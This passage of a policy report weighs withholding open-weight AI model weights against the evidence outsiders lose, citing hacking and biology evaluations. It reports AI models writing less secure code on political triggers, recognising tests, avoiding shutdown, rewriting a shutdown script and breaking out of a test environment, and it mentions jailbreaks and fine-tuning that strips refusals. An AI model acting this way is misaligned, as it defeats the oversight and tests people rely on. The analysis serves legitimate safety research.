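Some behaviour appears only when a prompt contains particular words. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, by the American security company CrowdStrike, found that R1 wrote significantly less secure code when the request mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or the banned religious group Falun Gong. In one example, R1 wrote secure code when the prompt left out a line saying that the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet. Remler reports that such words made severe flaws up to 50 per cent more likely. An ordinary coding test would miss this, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a report on Chinese models that ordinary evaluations may fail to detect differences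 in how these models behave. With the weights, researchers can try thousands of odd prompts without a provider noticing or cutting them off.

Testers who download a model can also retrain it to look for hidden abilities. A model that fails a test may lack the skill, or it may have learned not to show it. To find out which, a tester can fine-tune the model on examples of the task. Suppose a model solves 5 per cent of a set of laboratory problems, and training on 200 solved examples raises this to 60 per cent. The training itself could have taught the model the skill, so the tester also trains a model with no biology knowledge on the same examples. If that model reaches only 10 per cent, the first model probably had most of its skill already.

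Companies that offer fine-tuning of hosted models can reject training examples, and they would probably reject any about dangerous pathogens. Remler cites research suggesting that fine-tuning even on benign scientific data can bring out malicious behaviour in Chinese open-weight models, and notes that American ones share the weakness.

Researchers with the weights can also study how a model arrives at its answers. They can read its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it works, which an ordinary hosted service does not show. They can compare activations from obvious tests with those from ordinary work, look for a pattern that separates the two, then suppress that pattern and rerun the test. If the model's rate of avoiding shutdown then rose from, say, 12 to 30 per cent, this would suggest that it had been behaving well because it recognised the test. The researchers would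 also need to check that the model still did ordinary work normally, because the suppression might have damaged it in some other way.

This could help settle the doubt about the DeepSeek result. If the model were closed, only its developer or an auditor the developer allowed could do the same work. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that some of the institute's safety research requires access to weights.

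AISI also notes that providers can't change or withdraw an open-weight model that people are already using. Researchers can therefore run better tests on old models. If someone found a way next year to stop models recognising shutdown tests, researchers could apply it to this year's open models and check whether the earlier results were misleading.

### Tests that outsiders could run but often don't

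Models with published weights may still go untested. Remler wrote in June 2026 that independent evaluations of Chinese systems were scarce. The US Department of Commerce, which includes CAISI, had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months late.

The gap is especially odd in biology, one of the areas where people most want evidence. According to Remler, the most rigorous studies of how AI might help someone develop biological weapons consistently leave out Chinese models. One study from February 2026 tested only models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Some evidence on Chinese models comes from a test of practical virology, on which R1 got 38.6 per cent of the text-only questions right, compared with a human average of 22.6 per cent. But answering such questions is very different from helping a novice through months of laboratory work.

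Cost is probably part of the reason. Even if each of the 2.4 trillion parameters in Alibaba's Qwen3.8 takes up only one byte, loading the model requires 2.4 terabytes of memory, which means at least a dozen high-end AI chips. A university group without those chips would have to rent a machine or use a copy hosted by someone else. The open weights would still let the group choose a host other than the developer, but it would no longer control the whole test.

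Open weights alone also don't give researchers all the information they want. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Without the data, researchers can't easily tell whether a model solved a difficult problem or repeated an answer it was trained on.

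Ordinary access to hosted models has also produced some useful findings. Remler describes a benchmark of harmful biology questions on which the refusal rate of ByteDance's closed Doubao models fell from 96 to 7 per cent while Chinese developers were moving to models that reason at length before answering. The rate for Tencent's Hunyuan models fell from 98 to 6 per cent. Refusal rates recovered only after public benchmarks exposed the drop. Outsiders were able to detect the problem in Doubao without its weights, and the publicity apparently led the developers to fix it.

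### Kimi K3 before and after its weights came out

Governments have also tested an open model before its weights were available. On 23 July 2026, CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills, four days before Moonshot released the weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a benchmark that gives a model a known software vulnerability and measures whether the model can turn it into a working attack.

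According to The Decoder, the test used 41 vulnerabilities from V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Kimi K3's score was still a new high for a model whose developer had promised to publish the weights. The model did not refuse to help with the attacks.

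Kimi K3's weak safeguards made it easy to test from outside. If it had refused requests, the two institutes would have had to get round the refusals, ask Moonshot for help or wait four days for the weights. Hosted access can also fail for reasons unrelated to safety. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because it lacked the computing power to meet demand. An independent researcher who had not already signed up might have had to wait for the weights.

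AISI planned to wait for the weights before adding Kimi K3 to its main comparison of open and closed models. In August, after the weights came out, the American security company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had broken out of a British government environment for testing hacking skills. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) compared this with earlier breaches involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Any competent company can run such a test on an open model and publish the results. When a closed model breaks out during a developer's private tests, the public usually finds out only if the developer or a victim reports it.

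### How outsiders learn about the strongest closed models

The best recent evidence about how well AI can hack came from closed models, and collecting it required the developer's cooperation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

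AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer could not do. A team with only the public versions might have seen mostly refusals and badly underestimated the models. But nobody can repeat the test without OpenAI's permission, so even the published findings don't count as public evidence.

Government testers can also track closed models over several years. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that leading models completed hour-long software tasks less than 5 per cent of the time in late 2023 and more than 40 per cent by the time of the report. It also found that in 2025 they began to complete hacking tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience. Open-weight models would have shown the same trend some months later.

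METR, an independent American research organisation, also provides public evidence by estimating the length of tasks an AI model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Using METR's data, Mozilla estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 would succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours. METR can measure this without a model's weights, but it needs access to the model and permission to use it heavily.

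Developers have the best access to their internal-only models and can run any test they like, but outsiders mostly have to rely on the results developers choose to report. Withholding the weights of open models would not affect this evidence.

### How far open models are behind

Open models can still be a guide to closed ones if they are not too far behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched the best open model's score on a general index of capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared.

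Most estimates of the lag in hacking are longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had half a year earlier.

AISI's July comparison tested models on short tasks and simulated networks. On the 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, the earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it. The main network took 32 steps to break into completely, which AISI thought would take an expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had few networks and could not tell whether a model had stalled for lack of hacking skill or because it was bad at long tasks. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of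 the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's new model did about as well on three better-defended networks as a closed model Anthropic had released in June. Neither model could complete AISI's hardest network.

| Source | What it measures | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
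| Raschka | General capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task, from METR's data | Several | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4 months between releases |

The lag may be longer for hacking than for general ability, but this is uncertain because the estimates use different models and tests. The estimates also count from the date a closed model became available, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company used a model internally for three months before selling it, a measured lag of three months would mean a true lag of six.

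### What an open model reveals about a closed one

An open model gives a rough minimum for what the best closed models can do. If anyone can download a model that can break into a moderately secure network, the best closed models can almost certainly do the same, at least with their safeguards off. This evidence is useful when a developer says little about its model, or when a government doubts that a capability exists.

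Open models also let researchers develop methods that they can later apply to closed ones. A way of detecting when a model recognises a test might work on several models, since most have similar designs. But the results may not hold for other models. A 40 per cent rate of avoiding shutdown in DeepSeek's model is weak evidence of the rate in OpenAI's, because the companies train their models differently.

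The lag limits what an open model can show about the latest closed one. Mozilla's figures allow a rough estimate of the gap. The length of task that closed models can complete has been doubling about every 5.5 months, so if open models are *L* months behind, closed models can handle tasks about 2^(*L*/5.5) times as long. That is 1.74 times as long for a lag of 4.4 months and about 2.4 times for seven months.

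An analyst could adjust for a ratio of two if capabilities improved smoothly, but they don't always. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on a network that GPT-6 Astra then broke into on every completed run. If the best evidence available had been an open model equal to GPT-5.6 Sol, researchers could have studied its weights for months and still not known that the next closed model would succeed. In July, AISI declined to predict whether open models would match the big improvements that closed models had made in the spring.

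Open models may also depend on closed ones more than they appear to. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities that its developers extracted from American models. Extraction usually means training a new model on an existing one's answers. If the committee is right, open models probably resemble the closed models whose answers they were trained on, which makes them better evidence about those models. But developers can extract capabilities only from models they can query. If American companies kept their strongest models for internal use, Chinese open models might fall further behind and reveal less about those American models.

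### What would disappear if developers withheld weights

If developers stopped publishing their most capable weights, outsiders could no longer retrain those models freely, study their activations, run them without a provider's filters, or return to the same version years later. Older open models would remain available but become less informative as closed models improved. At the rate in Mozilla's figures, closed models could handle tasks about 4.5 times as long after a year.

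Developers could still provide other evidence by commissioning assessments like Concordia AI's, disabling safeguards for AISI, or letting selected researchers examine a model's internal workings. The terms of each arrangement would determine whether the public learned the results. DeepSeek agreed not to veto Concordia AI's findings, but a developer that feared prosecution over a model's capabilities would have a strong reason to refuse such a condition.

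Some benchmarks can be run by anyone through a hosted service, so they don't require open weights. Outsiders could still run them if a developer closed its model but kept selling access, though the results would be hard to interpret wherever the model refused. If the developer kept the model internal, outsiders could no longer run these benchmarks and would have to rely on leaks, incidents too large to hide, and the developer's own reports.

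The loss would probably be greater for Chinese models than for American ones. Remler found that no technical paper on a Chinese model mentioned testing for biological risks, whereas American developers covered them widely. Chinese companies have started to disclose more since then, as DeepSeek did with Concordia AI. But Western governments cannot order a Chinese developer to give them access, and a Chinese safety group might hesitate to publish findings that would embarrass Beijing. For many foreign researchers, downloading the weights is the only form of access that does not depend on the goodwill of a Chinese company or its government.

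## How much risk does withholding dangerous weights remove?

Anyone can use openly released weights without permission, which helps criminals as much as foreign researchers. Withholding the weights denies the model to both groups, unless they can get something comparable elsewhere. The risk removed therefore depends on who has to wait for a comparable model, how long they wait, and what they would have done with the withheld one in the meantime.

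### What a developer gives up by publishing

AISI points out that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, filter requests, ban customers and withdraw the model. Suppose somebody discovers a year after launch that a model can help design a dangerous virus. A developer hosting the model can add a filter the same day. If the weights are public, the developer can fix the next version, but people who want to misuse the model will keep the old one.

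Fine-tuning can also remove an open model's refusals. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained a copy to comply with unsafe requests (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The copy refused almost none of them and kept its general abilities. Researchers are working on safeguards that survive such retraining, but Wallace and colleagues thought developers would probably need new methods to keep releasing open models safely.

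Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data may be harder than it sounds. OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology-related training data for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model whose data was not cut this way. More thorough filtering might still work, since halving the data is a mild measure.

A falsely reassuring safety test does more damage when the model is open, because the developer can't take the weights back. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe (quoted in Zhang 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*).

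Safeguards on hosted models can also be bypassed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals on many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because these models are hosted, their developers can at least patch the jailbreaks.

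### Who has to wait

Withholding a model delays only the people who can't get a substitute. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns this observation into a mathematical model with three groups:

- *Sophisticated adversaries*, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, or use a foreign release.
- *Opportunistic misusers* have few resources and use whatever is easy to get.
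- *Defenders* are the many people and organisations who maintain software and protect networks, often on small budgets.

In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year, an average wait of about 1.05 years, and defenders find them at a rate of 0.70 a year, an average wait of about 1.43 years. These values are illustrative, not estimated from data. Because each rate is constant, a group that has searched for a year without success is no more likely to succeed in the next month than it was in the first. If the rate is λ, the chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*).

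In the simplest version, everyone can use the model as soon as the developer publishes it. By time *t*, publication has made a difference only to those who would otherwise still have nothing. If *q* is how much a group can do with the model, release adds an average capability of

*q* × e^(−λ*t*)

With *q* set to 1 for everybody, the results after one year are as follows.

| Group | Rate per year | Chance of having a substitute anyway | Capability that release adds |
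|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic misusers | About 0 | About 0% | About 1 |

Release adds more to defenders than to sophisticated adversaries, because more of the adversaries would have found another route. This is the best argument against withholding, but it is sensitive to *q*. Commey's baseline makes the model slightly more useful for attack (1.10) than for defence (0.95), which brings the two figures to 0.43 and 0.47. With those values, release adds more to adversaries during the first seven months and more to defenders after that.

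The figures also aren't enough to decide whether to release the weights, because they measure capability and not what people do with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit of capability prevents 10 units of harm in the hands of defenders and causes 10 in the hands of sophisticated adversaries. Release then prevents 5.0 units of harm and causes 3.9, a net benefit. But if a unit of capability causes just 2 units of harm in the hands of opportunistic misusers, who gain the most from release, the total harm caused rises to 5.9, more than release prevents. Any lasting damage from being unable to recall the weights would add to that total.

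### When open release beats control

Controlled access does less good the faster sophisticated adversaries can get around it, so there may be a rate above which open release is better. Commey derives this threshold for a simple version in which harm rises in proportion to capability. First, work out how much worse release would be than control if these adversaries could never find a substitute. Then divide that by the harm they would do if they had the model from the start, and call the result θ. If θ is between 0 and 1, the threshold is

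λ* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

where ρ is the rate at which the calculation discounts the future, 0.35 a year in the baseline. If θ is 0.4, release is better whenever adversaries would need less than about 4.3 years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.8, perhaps because opportunistic misuse is severe, they would have to need less than about nine months. If θ is more than 1, control is better however resourceful the adversaries are, and if it is negative, release is.

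Commey then compares four policies in a fuller version, in which a large advantage for attackers does disproportionate harm. The comparison covers 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including the substitute rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the benefits of wide access.

| Policy | What the developer does | Combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Hosts the model or admits approved users, and keeps the weights | 18.3% |
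| Defender-first window | Gives selected defenders the model, then publishes the weights | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open release | Publishes the weights at once, with refusals and other default safeguards | 43.6% |
| Minimally restricted open release | Publishes the weights at once, with few safeguards | 6.8% |

These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7 per cent of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3 per cent with wider ones. The comparison is more useful for identifying which inputs matter. Controlled access was best in only 2.5 per cent of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, but 38.2 per cent in the highest. The speed of sophisticated adversaries mattered less, with controlled access's share falling from 25.3 per cent in the slowest quarter to 12.9 per cent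 in the fastest.

Safeguarded open release does well partly because Commey assumes that removable safeguards still deter casual misusers. In the baseline, they deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and make defenders 13 per cent less effective. Nobody has measured either figure, but developers publish refusal rates. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that, in the company's tests, its open-weight model Beam refused or redirected 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones.

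A high refusal rate probably overstates how much a model's safeguards deter misuse. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, so a misuser with no technical skill can download a copy with the refusals already removed. If most casual misusers know this, the case for safeguarded open release is weaker than Commey's baseline suggests.

### Giving defenders a head start

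Z.ai gave defenders a short period of early access to GLM-5.3 when it launched the model in August 2026. It had trained the model specifically to find software vulnerabilities, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that at first only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with these partners.

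A window gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes. Commey gives the chance of this as

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which the selected defenders deploy protection, λ is the adversaries' substitute rate and τ is the length of the window in years. In the baseline μ is 2.5, so defenders take about five months on average. A two-week window then has a 9 per cent chance of success, a three-month window 42 per cent, and a one-year window 70 per cent. Even an endless window would not get above 72 per cent, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute first.

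Defenders' speed matters more than the window's length. If Z.ai's partners could deploy protection in a week on average, its two-week window would have had an 85 per cent chance of success. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months, even a one-year window has only an 11 per cent chance.

A security fix protects users only after they install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A developer that ends its window when the fixes are written may therefore end it too early.

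### Rival releases and partial substitutes

Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. In practice, another company may publish a comparable model, giving both groups a substitute on the same day. Opportunistic misusers would get it too, so their substitute rate may be well above zero.

Suppose that a comparable open-weight model appears after six months on average, which is roughly the lag in hacking ability between open and closed models. This adds 2 a year to every group's rate. With *q* at 1, publishing then adds 0.48 for sophisticated adversaries, 0.51 for defenders and 0.61 for opportunistic misusers after three months, but only 0.05, 0.07 and 0.14 after one year. A single developer that withholds its weights would therefore gain a few months of safety, mostly from opportunistic misusers.

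A ban could gain more time than that. If it stopped every developer from publishing comparable weights, the extra substitutes would disappear and the effect of withholding would return to the larger figures given earlier. But if developers in one large country kept publishing, the ban would achieve little more than one company withholding its weights alone.

Commey also assumes that a group either has an adequate substitute or has none, but real substitutes are often partial. A criminal might have a model that can find flaws in software but can't break into a network, and a better model would then add only part of the capability the criminal lacks. Publication doesn't give everyone equal access either. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised chips, which small hospitals and most opportunistic misusers are unlikely to own. Misusers could use a copy on a commercial host,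 but the host might monitor them.

The baseline also assumes that controlled access allows only 4 per cent as much opportunistic misuse as minimally restricted open release. The jailbreaks that Far.ai found suggest that the true figure could be higher, which would make controlled access less attractive. Another assumption favours open release, because the calculation always ranks the policies in the same order for their wider benefits, with open release at the top. Commey calls this the most consequential structural assumption. When the size of those benefits rose from the lowest quarter of its range to the highest, the share of combinations in which controlled access was best fell from 31.5 to 6.5 per cent.

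### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

The substitute rates remain guesses, but developers can test how much more capable a release is than what people already have. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this for gpt-oss in August 2025. They imagined an attacker who had skilled staff, specialised data and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. They then fine-tuned gpt-oss as such an attacker would, making it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking.

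For biology, they removed gpt-oss's refusals, trained it to use a web browser, and gave it extra practice on biological problems, including spotting errors in laboratory procedures. Its scores rose substantially on many tests, although it still fell short of human experts at finding those errors. OpenAI's hosted model o3 scored higher than the retrained gpt-oss on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and gpt-oss led by one point on that test. OpenAI had already judged that o3 could not give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

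The fine-tuned gpt-oss generally beat other open-weight models at biology, though often only slightly. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than a DeepSeek model with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available.

Fine-tuning hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. It mostly failed through mistakes that had little to do with security, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning promising approaches too early.

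The comparison was biased in both directions. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with rival open models they had not fine-tuned, which probably exaggerated what releasing gpt-oss would add. But they also compared it with a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the hosted model. For a misuser who can't jailbreak o3, gpt-oss would add more than the comparison suggests.

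OpenAI published the model partly because of these results, but Wallace and colleagues warned that small increases can add up. If each new open model scored three points higher than the last, ten releases would raise the best score by 30 points.

### Newer comparisons in hacking

Open models became much better at hacking over the following year, but in July 2026 they still trailed the best closed ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the open GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. NIST published similar results for Kimi K3 two weeks later. Both assessments tested the closed models with the companies' outer layer of safeguards switched off.

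| Test | Open model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Building attacks from known flaws (CAISI) | GLM-5.2: 21% | 38% to 57% |
| Difficult hacking puzzles (CAISI) | GLM-5.2: 39% | 48% to 71% |
| Known flaws turned into full control of the target (NIST) | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack (NIST) | Kimi K3: step 17 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. NIST concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real network would be harder to attack.

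The gap narrowed again in August. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, which was higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Those two models were still better at building working attacks.

These scores compare open models with unguarded closed ones, which shows how far open models are behind the best technology. But an ordinary misuser can't get an unguarded closed model, so a release decision requires more than these scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but never refused to build an attack in ten longer tasks that did not state a malicious purpose. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch's account of tests by the non-profit SaferAI, reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the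 hacking benchmark, so GLM-5.2 is more useful to someone who can't get past Claude's refusals, even though it is the weaker model.

The right comparison for that person is with the best open model already available. The release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, for example, added only the capabilities that GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 lacked. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines.

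A lower price can add risk even when capability doesn't increase. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far as Opus, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The lower price matters most to criminals who try the same attack on many targets and need only a few to succeed.

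### Why biology is harder to measure

Recent comparisons in biology provide less evidence. SaferAI put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on both its biology and hacking tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently gave wrong instructions would look dangerous on its test, even though those instructions might delay a terrorist.

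Even correct answers help some people much more than others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that someone working alone mainly gains information and help with troubleshooting, but lacks the skill to do the physical work. An organised group can turn the same information into a working plan by pooling its members' skills and equipment. A state program already has experts, so it may gain less in relative terms, but even a modest improvement could matter more if it also has advanced laboratories.

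A single biology score therefore can't measure marginal risk for every kind of attacker. Zhang proposes that developers specify the attacker before each test, including the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. The gpt-oss tests show why this would help. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a large budget and a skilled AI team, but OpenAI's biology threshold concerned help for novices. We may learn little about what a novice could do with the published version by testing a model that such a team has fine-tuned, unless the team shares its work.

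Withholding dangerous weights is likely to reduce the biological risk posed by small organised groups more than that posed by lone amateurs or states, since the groups can use the information but may lack good substitutes for the weights. Nobody appears to have tested this directly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes the added risk of open models over closed ones as unclear.

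### Attackers and defenders so far

Records of misuse could settle some of these arguments, but misuse of open models is hard to observe. A company that hosts a model can search its logs and report what criminals tried to do. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer has no logs, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker used. A lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that misuse is rare.

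ThreatCluster's *Open-Weight AI Model GLM-5.2 Sparks Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) reports that ways to bypass GLM-5.2's safeguards were circulating on Russian-language hacker forums within days of its release. The page is an aggregator's summary that describes potential phishing and fraud but identifies no victims. It suggests criminals were interested in the model, but doesn't show that the model let them do anything new.

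A better-documented case of an open model helping defenders comes from July 2026, when an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. According to Commey, the company's security team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but commercial hosted models refused, apparently because the records contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis by running the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the sensitive records inside the company.

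OpenAI's investigation found that the attack on another company came mainly from one of OpenAI's internal-only models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Withholding the model's weights had kept it from criminals but had not prevented the attack.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this overstates the benefit, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. The Hugging Face case only partly supports Delangue, because an AI company's staff can set up their own model much more easily than a hospital's can. Commey also points out that emergency responders could keep a vetted private model ready or get special access to a hosted one, and neither would require publishing the weights.

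## When does the loss of evidence outweigh the reduction in risk?

Withholding a dangerous model's weights prevents some misuse but also deprives the public of some evidence. We can compare the two effects by measuring both in harm avoided. The benefit of withholding is the harm that misusers would have done with the model before they got a substitute. The value of the evidence is the chance that it changes somebody's decision, multiplied by the harm that the better decision avoids. Evidence that nobody acts on therefore has no value by this measure, even if it interests researchers.

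### An example with invented units

Suppose withholding a model would prevent 10 units of harm. If the developer published the weights, outsiders would have a 0.2 chance of finding something that led to a defence worth 30 units, such as a fix to widely used software. The expected value of that evidence is 0.2 × 30, or 6 units, so withholding is better by 4. This calculation leaves out the other benefits of openness, such as competition and privacy, which would favour publishing.

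If misusers can soon get a substitute, withholding the model might prevent only 4 units of harm, less than the 6 units lost in evidence, so publishing becomes the better choice. But if evaluators can test the withheld model and preserve half the evidence, the loss falls to 3 units and withholding is better again.

The loss of evidence also depends on how misusers get the capability instead. The public learns nothing when a criminal steals a copy of the weights. If a rival publishes a comparable model, misusers get the capability, but outsiders can study the rival's weights, so much of the evidence still becomes available, though later. If the delay reduces the evidence's value by a third, the loss is only 2.

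| Situation | Harm that withholding prevents | Value of the lost evidence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute for some time | 10 | 6 | Withhold |
| Stolen copy soon available | 4 | 6 | Publish |
| Stolen copy soon available, evaluators preserve half the evidence | 4 | 3 | Withhold |
| Rival soon publishes a comparable model | 4 | 2 | Withhold |

More generally, withholding is better when

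W > (1 − s) × p × D

where W is the harm that withholding prevents, s is the share of the evidence that survives it, p is the chance that the full evidence would change a decision, and D is the harm that the better decision would avoid. If W is 10, D is 30 and none of the evidence survives, publishing is better only if p is above one third. If W is 4, p needs to be above only 13 per cent.

Nobody has measured these quantities for a real model, and p may be the hardest to estimate. Public findings sometimes change what developers do. For example, the refusal rates of Chinese models recovered after benchmarks showed how far they had fallen. In other cases the connection is doubtful. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek published its policy on releasing weights about a week after Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its shutdown script. A 12-page policy probably took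 longer than a week to write, so the timing is weak evidence that the finding prompted it.

Neither finding required downloading the weights. The calculation should count only what outsiders would learn from the weights and could not learn from a hosted service, so p is smaller than the general usefulness of AI testing might suggest. If the alternative to open release is hiding the model completely, the loss also includes everything outsiders could have learned from a hosted version.

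W and D probably rise together. A model that is very good at breaking into networks would do more harm in criminals' hands, but a warning about it would also be more useful. The evidence may therefore be most valuable for the models that are most dangerous to publish. For those models, the share of the evidence that evaluators can preserve matters a great deal.

### Lawful models that developers close out of caution

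If a ban is vague about what it covers, some developers will close lawful models because they can't be sure how a regulator will rule. Withholding these models prevents little misuse. Bengio and colleagues write that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, though this depends on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Evidence about a harmless model can still reassure people who want to use the model or help researchers develop better tests.

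Suppose a ban leads developers to close ten models near the legal limit, four of them prohibited and six lawful. Withholding each prohibited model prevents 10 units of harm and loses evidence worth 6, for a net gain of 4. Withholding each lawful model prevents 1 unit of harm and loses evidence worth 2, for a net loss of 1. The ban then produces a net gain of 10. If the limit were so vague that developers closed 20 lawful models along with the four prohibited ones, the ban would produce a net loss of 4. With these numbers, the ban does more harm than good once developers close more than four lawful models for each prohibited one.

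A clearer line would reduce this loss. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, recommends only simplified evaluation and self-governance for open models well below the best closed ones. Developers of such models would have less reason to be cautious. But a model well below the best closed ones could still be dangerous, particularly if the best ones improve quickly.

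For more capable models, the framework treats open-weight models as dangerous at a lower level of capability than closed ones, because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards and use it anywhere. This makes sense for reducing misuse, but it also means withholding more models and losing more evidence.

In this framework, the threshold also depends on how well a society can absorb the harm. A country that screens orders for synthetic DNA and patches its software quickly could tolerate a more capable open model than a country that does neither. But a developer can't publish weights for only the well-prepared country. A model that would do little harm in the developer's own country may do much more elsewhere, and a calculation of W that covers only one country would leave out that harm.

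### Does restriction move AI out of sight?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting access to open models may move the risk instead of reducing it. If governments offer no supervised alternative, people turn to unauthorised tools and foreign providers, and activity that was partly visible to auditors moves to places with little oversight.

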